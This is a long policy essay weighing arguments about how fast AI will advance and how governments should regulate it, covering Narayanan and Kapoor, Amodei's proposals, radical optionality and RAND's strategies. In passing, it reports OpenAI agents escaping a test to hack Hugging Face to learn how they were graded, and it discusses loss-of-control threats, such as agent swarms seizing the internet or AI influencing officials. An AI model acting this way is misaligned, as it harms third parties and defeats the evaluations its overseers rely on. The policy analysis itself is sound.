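The premise about power comes from the same essay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters for society, and that humans owe most of theirs to tools and organizations rather than to their brains. Better AI is also a better tool for people, so it can raise human performance along with its own. The premise is the title of an October 2026 interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn’t Power*. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan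 draws the practical conclusion that testing a model does not show whether products built on it are useful, since a model may pass a bar exam without saving a law firm any time.

This leads to their central claim about policy, made in the guide, that benefits and risks are "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". If so, regulators would have many places to act after a model exists, including the product, the employer and the hospital, and could use existing law on negligence or medical devices. They would need to worry less about how fast the models improve.

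### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow institutions do not protect against criminals. Derek Thompson made a related argument in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He accepted their account of the labor market but not their view of the risks. He argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers do not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary regulation.

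Kapoor and Narayanan answered the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They defined an extraordinary intervention by three features: it restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, it burdens people not directly responsible for that harm, and it bypasses normal government processes. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic a month later had all three. Kapoor and Narayanan rated a rumored order on voluntary testing before release as fairly low on the scale, and thought a good version could give defenders time to prepare.

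Kapoor and Narayanan object to stronger controls because they think the controls would not hold. Nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly, but it was somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to get. The techniques for building AI, by contrast, are widely known, and they estimate that models anyone can use trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then access to the companies' own services. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Kapoor and Narayanan probably give too little weight to chips, which are a physical bottleneck for training a frontier model, though much less of one for copying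 a finished model.

They recommend resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their best example is software that finds security holes automatically. For years, anyone has been able to download such programs, which search code on a scale no human can match. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and security improved. For AI-assisted hacking, resilience would mean providing money and experts to schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies that cannot defend themselves. For biological weapons, it would mean better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, because an attacker with instructions from a chatbot still needs supplies, equipment and skill.

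They acknowledge that earlier transitions did not go smoothly. Fifteen-year-olds once brought down leading online stores and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage. They also think governments have done too little. They call the record on resilience "underwhelming", and as of May 2026 they had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people worried about superintelligence also want. Hardly anyone who has thought the argument through is satisfied with the actual response. Even the best-known defenders of the "normal" view would say that governments are right to stay low on the ladder but have put far too little money and staff into preparing.

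Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust numerical estimates of catastrophic risk. Insurers can price fire insurance because they have data on thousands of fires. No comparable data exist for AI catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the estimates a bad foundation for policy and would rather fund research that reduces the uncertainty, according to a summary of their essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). This is a fair objection to precise numbers but a weaker argument for any particular policy, because their own expectation of slow change over decades has no actuarial data behind it either.

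### Who gains from the predictions

A separate argument is that when a company says its product will soon be the most powerful technology in history, it is also advertising the product. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, describes a story in which superintelligence is inevitable and only the people building it can keep everyone else safe. Politicians who believe this story will tend to let the companies set the rules, and they may spend their limited time on hypothetical disasters instead of harms that people already suffer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's downsides, including inequality, to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism.

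In *Beware the AI Prophets*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Maybe, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says she thinks an executive's announcement that AI will do your job next year works as a command. Employers who believe it buy the software and reorganize around it, which makes the forecast come true. This is a good reason to ask who benefits from a forecast, but it gives little reason to think the forecast is inflated, since a self-fulfilling prediction is still correct.

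People with the opposite politics also attribute the warnings to commercial interest. Marc Andreessen, a major investor in AI companies, has accused some executives of stoking fear to win regulations that would shut out startups and open-source competitors. Companies could thus use the same warnings either to avoid rules or to get them. Because a commercial motive can explain both, it is weak evidence about whether the warnings are true.

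The companies do have a commercial motive to exaggerate, but that is a reason to discount only the predictions of people who share it. The AI Futures Project and METR do not sell frontier models, and their estimates are among the most dramatic. Todd found that superforecasters, who also have nothing to sell, misjudged recent progress by more than company leaders did. Even the computer scientist Cal Newport, a fierce critic of the companies, wrote in September 2026 that the more he talks to people connected to OpenAI and Anthropic, the more he thinks a sincere belief in superintelligence drives their behavior.

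Some critics doubt the predictions but do not conclude that governments can relax. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, holds that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that larger language models will not get there. But he also thinks that people who believe they are in a race for humanity's future become careless about the damage they do on the way, and he wants outside intervention against the companies. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that AI executives' warnings may be self-serving, and they still warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

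### The record of long-range prediction

In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and inferred a general "Law of Acceleration" for technology, which he later extended to thought. By 1909 he had calculated that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use Adams to show how old the present argument is. People take a steadily rising curve, assume it describes history as a whole, and read off a date.

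Fisher and Severini trace the habit through later writers. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge argued in 1983 that a "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs would be unrecognizable, was more certain than the technical route to it. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works at Google, knew that single technologies level off, but he argued that a faster-improving one replaces each of them, so the overall curve keeps rising. He put the singularity in the mid-2040s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful. He said that radical change was likely if current trends continue and superintelligence is technically possible, and that nobody could guarantee either condition.

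Fisher and Severini conclude from this history that AGI forecasts depend heavily on beliefs that computer science cannot settle, such as which period of the past is the right guide and whether progress tends to accelerate or level off. They think that anyone who calls transformation inevitable carries a heavy burden of proof. They also worry that belief in inevitability creates pressure to race, because people who expect somebody to build AGI would rather build it first.

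The argument is strong against Kurzweil and much weaker against the forecasts made in 2026. Lifland and colleagues give probabilities, not certainties, and most of the dates in dispute are a few years away. The trend in AI's performance on software tasks may be a decent guide to its performance on them next year, even though a century of coal output is a poor guide to thought in general. Over such short periods, the people making large claims have the better record. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of AI's development up to 2026 that has held up well.

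Narayanan and Kapoor agree about that scenario and call its technical predictions "eerily accurate". But they add that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. One scenario by one forecaster is weak evidence, though this result is what one would expect if technical progress is easier to predict than its consequences.

Some skeptics go further and call near-term forecasts baseless. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argues that nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build a machine smarter than people, since anyone who could would already have built it. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that this argument would rule out foreseeing any invention. He seems right, since the physicist Leo Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, before he knew which element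 would sustain one.

### How fast AI spreads

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, argues that they look at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. While a hospital deliberates for a long time before buying a sepsis predictor, its doctors just open ChatGPT, often without telling anyone. One study the paper cites found that 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that adoption among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Because AI is general and takes instructions in ordinary language, people can use it much as they would use an assistant, which removes much of the institutional delay.

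Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that diffusion should be judged by how long people use a tool and for what, not by whether they have access to it. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but much of the use was for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The gap between 76 and 12 percent probably comes mostly from what each survey counted. Neither number measures how often AI changed what a doctor did.

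The AI Futures Project has a better argument. In its scenario, the important adopters are the AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies will readily use their own models, and few regulations stand in the way. If AI then speeds up AI research, capabilities could leap ahead while hospitals are still deciding whether to adopt it. Alexander and colleagues also doubt that the external limits on progress are fixed. Self-driving cars needed two decades of careful testing, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay may reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from experience.

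Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement cannot remove external obstacles, so an AI that has redesigned itself would still have to wait for a drug trial, a building permit or a change in the law. The AI Futures Project expects a sufficiently capable AI to get around some of those obstacles, for instance by influencing the officials who impose them. This seems to be the central disagreement, and current evidence can't settle it because no existing system is as capable as the AI in question. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.

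*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's inference rather than the facts. They infer from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies, and therefore that it should be treated as normal. But effects could be gradual at first and sudden later. The essay accepts that their policy conclusions may still be correct, because an abnormal technology makes it more important for the United States and its allies not to slow down their defenses.

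### The evidence of 2026

AI's abilities have grown faster than most skeptics expected. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Williams notes that the horizon for certain software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019, and every three to four months from 2024. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on November 20, 2026, METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

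AI progressed even faster in mathematics. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams suggests that the proof might be the field's most important advance in a century. Earlier that year, AI had solved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. Newport may still be right that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, but critics can no longer support that claim by arguing that language models are shallow.

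Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. One person's change of mind is only modest evidence, and this one relies on an analogy between mathematics and AI research that may be imperfect, because a computer can check a proof in full, while an AI research idea may take weeks of expensive experiments to test.

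None of this bears much on whether institutions are slow to adopt AI, since no hospital or law firm has to adopt a proof. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone doubt their view, because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. So far the economy has behaved as they expected. Thompson wrote in May 2026 that American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation.

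Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the clearest support for the premise that a test score is not the same as useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 17, 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, a large difference in practical usefulness that was not reflected in Epoch's index of benchmarks, where the two roughly tie. However, two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when they analyzed a data center, and Fable's average is close enough to a demanding employer's standard that the remaining gap is a weak basis for a policy for the next decade.

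Tests of hacking are much closer to real-world conditions. On December 1, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team might therefore do better, but a small hospital has no such team.

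This result counts against the premise that ordinary regulation can keep up. It supports Kapoor and Narayanan's advice, because a defender can also spend $168 to find the vulnerabilities in a network. But they also estimate that an ability only a few companies control today will be widely available within months. Schools and power grids cannot replace their software that quickly, and the governments that would have to pay for the work have a record that Kapoor and Narayanan call underwhelming. For cyberattacks at least, controls that give defenders a few more months may be much more valuable than the two suggest.

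An incident in July 2026 raises doubts about their claim that risks arise when companies deploy AI. During a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. This happened without any customer adopting the agents. Newport blames reckless experiments, and expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies carry on as they are. His explanation is compatible with the view that some dangers begin inside the company. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offer what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

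Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, is a well-informed skeptic whose forecasts are still far from the AI Futures Project's. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a November 27 debate on Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20 percent chance that an explosion in AI research will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That is late by Silicon Valley standards, but it leaves only 14 years to prepare for the end of most human work, a change very unlike the arrival of electricity. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics, thinks their best arguments show at most that the predictions are wrong about speed and scale, and that nobody has a conclusive argument even for that.

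### What would refute each side

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear and repeated win for AI at either task would count heavily against their claim that human limits rarely matter outside games like chess. Even stronger evidence against them would be AI companies automating their own research, followed within a year or two by large effects on the wider economy or on military power, because their theory requires outside obstacles to slow such effects.

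The large claims would look doubtful if AI research became almost fully automated without progress speeding up much, or if progress did speed up but the world outside the AI companies went on as before. An easier test will be possible sooner, in late 2027. If time horizons are still doubling every few months by then but models still fail Epoch's staff standard, time horizons measure something narrower than the ability to do a job.

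If a predicted date passed without transformative AI, that would be only limited evidence against the fast view. Suppose somebody considers the fast and slow views equally likely. On the fast view, following Lifland and colleagues, AI better than top experts at nearly everything has about a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor have not given a number for the slow view, but suppose the chance is 2 percent. If 2028 begins without such a system, this person should still put about a one-in-three chance on the fast view. If the system does arrive before then, that chance should rise to about 96 percent, but it would be late to start writing the rules.

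## The view that small steps are right while the danger is uncertain

Some argue that a government unsure whether the fast forecasts are right should start with small steps, even if the danger may be enormous. They reason that nobody yet knows what form the danger will take, and detailed rules written in advance tend to address the wrong problem. Information and expert staff cost little and are useful in almost any future, so governments should acquire those first and act more strongly once they know what the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor can count on slow institutions to provide time for this, but people who expect transformative AI soon cannot.

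### The case for small steps before AI

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can easily change its course but does not know what will go wrong. Once the harm is obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled an early British royal commission on the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

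Collingridge recommended making decisions whose mistakes are easy to recognize and reverse, rather than simply waiting. For AI, that advice counts against a rigid statute, but also against some of what companies do, such as publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A government that followed Collingridge would want AI systems to stay easy to withdraw while few people depend on them, which a disclosure law does not ensure.

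The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended small steps in his 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. In the textbook account of policymaking, officials rank all their goals, list every option and choose the best. Lindblom argued that nobody can do this for a complex problem, because the information does not exist and people disagree about the goals. In practice, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy. He thought they were right to, since they already know roughly how current policy works and have less to predict when the change is small. If the change fails, they can correct it quickly, and they learn something from the result about what to do next.

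Small steps also let people who want different things agree. A legislator worried about human extinction and one worried about fraud can both vote to make companies report incidents, without settling who is right about AI. Small steps need not mean slow change. In a 1979 sequel, *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through*, Lindblom argued that a rapid series of small changes can transform a policy sooner than a large reform that comes once in a generation.

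Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied to Lindblom in 1964 that muddling through works only when existing policy is already tolerable and both the problem and the means of dealing with it change slowly. AI fits the requirement of slow change poorly. If METR's doubling time of about 3.6 months held for two years, the length of one Congress, time horizons would grow about a hundredfold. Officials would be learning from models unlike the ones they had to regulate. Lindblom's method also assumes that a society survives its mistakes well enough to correct them, which people worried about catastrophe doubt.

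### Amodei's case for transparency first

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends small first steps even though he expects transformative AI soon. He compares governments to Treebeard, the wise walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI may go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses.

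Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon or might itself behave dangerously, but the company did not know how those risks would appear, how to test for them or what would reduce them. He cites the Collingridge dilemma and the argument, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well. A detailed law written then could have imposed pointless work on companies while missing the main dangers.

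Amodei's best evidence comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for handling dangerous capabilities. When the company gives itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, he writes, items that barely matter may take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from the list. Anthropic can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law. This experience is informative because few organizations have tried to follow such rules, though Anthropic is not neutral, since it prefers flexible rules. The same worry gave Amodei mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed.

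Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, expecting legislators to later use the disclosures to write narrow rules for the risks that proved real. It also favored export controls on chips and better data on AI's effects on jobs.

Amodei's second reason for starting there is political. Most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app, and hardly anyone would have supported more. He writes of the early measures, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." Small steps were the right policy if the obstacle was ignorance, but if it was politics, they were a compromise, and a stronger law might have been better had anyone been able to pass it.

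### His aviation-style proposal

By June 2026 Amodei thought both obstacles had weakened. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security, and the public had turned against leaving AI unregulated. He now wanted binding rules. He compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. His model for a regulator was the Federal Aviation Administration.

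Under his proposal, every model above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated AI research that could speed up the other three

If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit that power to the four risks and add protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The testers could work for a government agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

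Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed version, its *Advanced AI Framework*, at the same time. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes its terms. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months they would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one. Congress could override state laws only by passing federal rules at least as strict.

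Several features of the framework reflect the worry about early law. A regulator would review the thresholds at least once a year and eventually base them on what a model can do instead of on computing power, because Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time. The company also says it is surer of some parts than others. Half of the framework concerns society's defenses, such as screening orders for synthetic genes and repairing old software, but Anthropic admits it has few ideas for withstanding a loss of control.

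The comparison with aviation is limited because aircraft inspectors apply standards developed over decades of crashes and investigations, and nobody has a comparable standard for deciding whether a company might lose control of a model. A power to block releases would also not cover dangers that begin before release, as the Hugging Face attack did, although Amodei partly addresses this by including automated research among the four risks.

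### Why he stopped there

Amodei accepts that aviation may soon be the wrong model. The most powerful systems could come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials", in which case governments might need more aggressive measures. He is particularly worried about biology, because an attacker with a pathogen has a much greater advantage over defenders than a hacker has. But he writes, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves." He thinks regulators in mid-2026 can't design rules for that situation, just as regulators in 2024 couldn't have designed the ones he now wants.

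The weak point in Amodei's argument is that he does not say which observation would show that AI had moved from one category to the other. He gives no numerical threshold for loss of control, whereas Anthropic's companion framework on job losses ties its measures to the unemployment rate, according to The Decoder. At around 5 percent unemployment, the framework recommends measures such as wage insurance and training subsidies. At around 10 percent it recommends expanding unemployment insurance, and above historic highs it includes a universal basic income as a possible measure. The unemployment rate may respond late, but officials publish it every month and everyone can see when it crosses 10 percent.

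His caution applies mostly to restrictions on AI developers. Elsewhere in the essay he wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, an end to the government's bulk purchases of personal data, and a coalition of democracies that shares advanced chips and denies them to adversaries. In medicine he wants regulators to be less strict. Drug approval typically takes seven to eight years, and he fears that a large number of AI-designed drugs will overwhelm the approval process unless agencies prepare to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments.

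Amodei has a large commercial interest in where regulation stops. Anthropic filed a draft for a public share offering the same month he published the essay. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that by September the company was leading the AI race, had recorded two straight profitable quarters, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A market leader might like rules to end at tests it expects to pass. That suspicion is more plausible than the usual accusation that big companies want rules to crush startups, because the proposal's revenue and spending thresholds exempt startups. Still, he was asking for a power that officials could use against Anthropic. The Commerce Department sent the company a letter that month, based on what the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls undefined national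 security concerns. His proposed safeguards were meant to prevent that kind of decision.

Amodei held this position for about three months. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm of agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

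He explains the change with the same reasoning that made him cautious earlier. When people first called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, and he compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are good subjects for that research, so he now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

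In November Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled, although Democrats were due to take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Amodei's demands moved from the first rung of the ladder to the fourth in about a year. A defender of small steps can point out that he responded to evidence, as the theory recommends, but a government cannot change course as easily as one person because it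 has to pass a law.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the most systematic case for preparing now and regulating later. They assume that transformative AI might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that its military uses make some government oversight inevitable, and that the institutions needed for that oversight take years to build. If so, they argue, governments should avoid strict rules for now while making sure they could write and enforce good ones.

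The word "radical" refers to the spending. Winter and Bullock think governments should devote "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" to preparation. They argue that even if the money for some measure had a 95 percent chance of being wasted, a 5 percent chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify the spending many times over. The American and British budgets for testing AI both fail that standard.

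They support their caution about early rules with cases in which lawmakers guessed wrong:

- Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and personal computers made it mostly obsolete almost at once.
- California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.
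- The EU's AI Act regulates models rather than companies, and developers are often unsure whether changing an existing model creates a new one with a full set of duties.

The DeepSeek figure leaves out the research and earlier experiments behind the final run, so it understates what a newcomer would have to spend to match the leaders. The example still shows the problem with writing a number into a statute, because changing it would have required a new bill. Winter and Bullock also chose cases that suit their argument. They credit the hands-off approach to the early internet, but acknowledge elsewhere that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, reversed serious harm.

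They first recommend that developers publish what they safely can and report sensitive details to the federal government. The Biden administration proposed a similar reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Independent auditors should then check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. They also recommend a federal law to protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. California's protection covers only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks.

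Congress should also give CAISI a permanent legal basis, a wider mandate and more money. To compete for staff, the government could pay more and keep a reserve corps of private experts for emergencies. It should write security standards that protect model weights from foreign spies, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Agencies, rather than statutes, should define which models count as frontier models. Congress should not override state laws until it has decided on a federal policy. Winter and Bullock think the Senate was right in 2025 when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

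They leave out one obvious tool, broader emergency powers. These would help a government act fast if it suddenly discovered a dangerous model, but it could also use them to punish a company it disliked. They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War in which, in their view, officials used authorities meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a company that had only taken a lawful position in contract negotiations. They wrote this in April, two months before the Commerce Department's letter. Leaving out emergency powers makes their program safer but less useful in the fastest scenarios, where a new statute would take too long.

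Winter and Bullock give almost no weight to spending public money but treat harm to innovation as serious. Someone who accepts their 5 percent argument might ask why it does not also justify strict rules. They answer that restricting AI in democracies might not lower the overall risk, because authoritarian states would continue developing it, and that AI could help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that every rule that does real harm to innovation is a mistake. Third-party testing of a handful of companies, for instance, would delay some products without giving China the lead.

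### RAND's Freedom of Action strategy

The research organization RAND extended the idea from regulation to national strategy in a 2026 paper on what it calls "Freedom of Action". RAND wants the United States to keep the ability to secure a geopolitical advantage while ensuring that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence and still controls its future. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes the paper approvingly in *Import AI 473*.

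RAND considers seven strategies that the United States might eventually need. Three assume that people can live alongside superintelligence. The country could dominate its development, develop it jointly with other countries including China, or prepare through voluntary commitments, testing and plans for recovering from accidents. Three others aim to prevent superintelligence or survive it: a verified global moratorium, a domestic halt combined with threats to destroy foreign programs, and, if all else fails, self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI. The last is acceleration, which relies on markets and rapid improvement to make AI safe as it develops.

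The choice among them depends on five uncertainties: how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits, whether people and AI can coexist stably, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether technology controls can suppress a rival's program. For example, cooperation becomes attractive if countries can agree on restraint, but otherwise a country can limit its rivals only by coercion.

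Since nobody can answer these questions yet, RAND recommends spending on four kinds of preparation. The first is research on AI safety and on tools that keep people in control, and help for society during disruption. The second is a security system that can monitor frontier AI and the computing power it uses at home and abroad, verify international agreements and supply expert regulators. The third is an overhaul of the national security agencies. The fourth is support for citizens, companies and officials, including emergency plans and better public understanding of AI.

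Keeping a policy option open can cost money long before anyone uses it. A moratorium, for example, depends on verification. If a president decided in 2028 that the world needed one, the United States and China could not trust each other to obey it unless engineers had already built ways to check what data centers were doing. A government that has not paid for these tools has in effect given up the option of a moratorium, even if it never meant to.

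Other RAND researchers have made related proposals. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to AGI and preserve leaders' long-term choices, without racing for AGI or restricting progress toward it. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, recommend aiming for a society in which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and for a global security arrangement stable enough to allow it.

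Options can also conflict. An American attempt at dominance would make joint development with China harder, and every month of acceleration leaves less time to arrange a moratorium. Clark thinks that in September the United States was, in practice, mostly following the acceleration strategy. If so, the absence of strict laws did not mean that the country was keeping its options open.

### When waiting is worth the risk

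A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows what the case for waiting depends on. Suppose the danger has a 0.2 probability of being real and, if real, causes a loss of 100. A strict rule costs 10 and averts 80 of that loss. Building the capacity to act later costs 1.

Doing nothing costs 20 on average. A strict rule now costs 10 for certain, plus a one-in-five chance of the remaining loss of 20, for an expected cost of 14. A government that builds capacity and waits pays 1 for certain. If the danger is real, there is a chance q that the government notices and acts in time. It then pays 10 for the rule and suffers the remaining loss of 20. Otherwise it suffers the full loss of 100. The expected cost of waiting is

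1 + 0.2 × [30q + 100(1 − q)] = 21 − 14q.

This is less than 14 only if q exceeds 0.5. The threshold rises quickly as the danger becomes more likely:

| Probability that the danger is real | Do nothing | Strict rule now | Build capacity and wait | When waiting beats the strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 12 | 11 − 7q | Always |
| 0.2 | 20 | 14 | 21 − 14q | q above 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 51 − 35q | q above about 0.89 |
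| 0.9 | 90 | 28 | 91 − 63q | Never |

Winter and Bullock's claim that governments should build capacity holds up very well here. If the danger has a probability of 0.2, building capacity is better than doing nothing as long as the chance of acting in time is above about 7 percent. Their further claim that governments should hold off on strict rules holds up much less well. Someone who thinks the danger is as likely as not should want a strict rule now unless the government is almost certain to act in time.

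The calculation assumes that an early rule works as well as a later one, which favors acting now. If the early rule misfires and averts only 40, its expected cost rises from 14 to 22, which is worse than doing nothing. Amodei's 95 percent and Winter and Bullock's obsolete statutes are evidence about how much an early rule would avert. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which favors waiting. If a government that faces no danger has a one-in-four chance of imposing the rule by mistake, the expected cost of waiting rises by 2, and q has to exceed about 0.64.

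### Late signals and missing capacity

Critics of waiting doubt that q is high. For a government to act in time, a warning has to appear before the disaster, enough people have to agree on what it means, and officials have to impose a rule that works. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success given the ones before it, the chance of all three is only 51 percent, which is barely enough in the first version of the example. If the odds of danger are even, each step would need about a 96 percent chance of success.

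The warning may come late because AI improves quickly and developers sometimes discover a model's abilities only after they have built it. It may also be ambiguous. Amodei found the Hugging Face attack alarming enough to change his policy, but he acknowledged that others could easily dismiss it because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. In a shorter version of the argument for optionality, published in July, Bullock (2026) concedes that he cannot promise "that everyone will agree" on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate.

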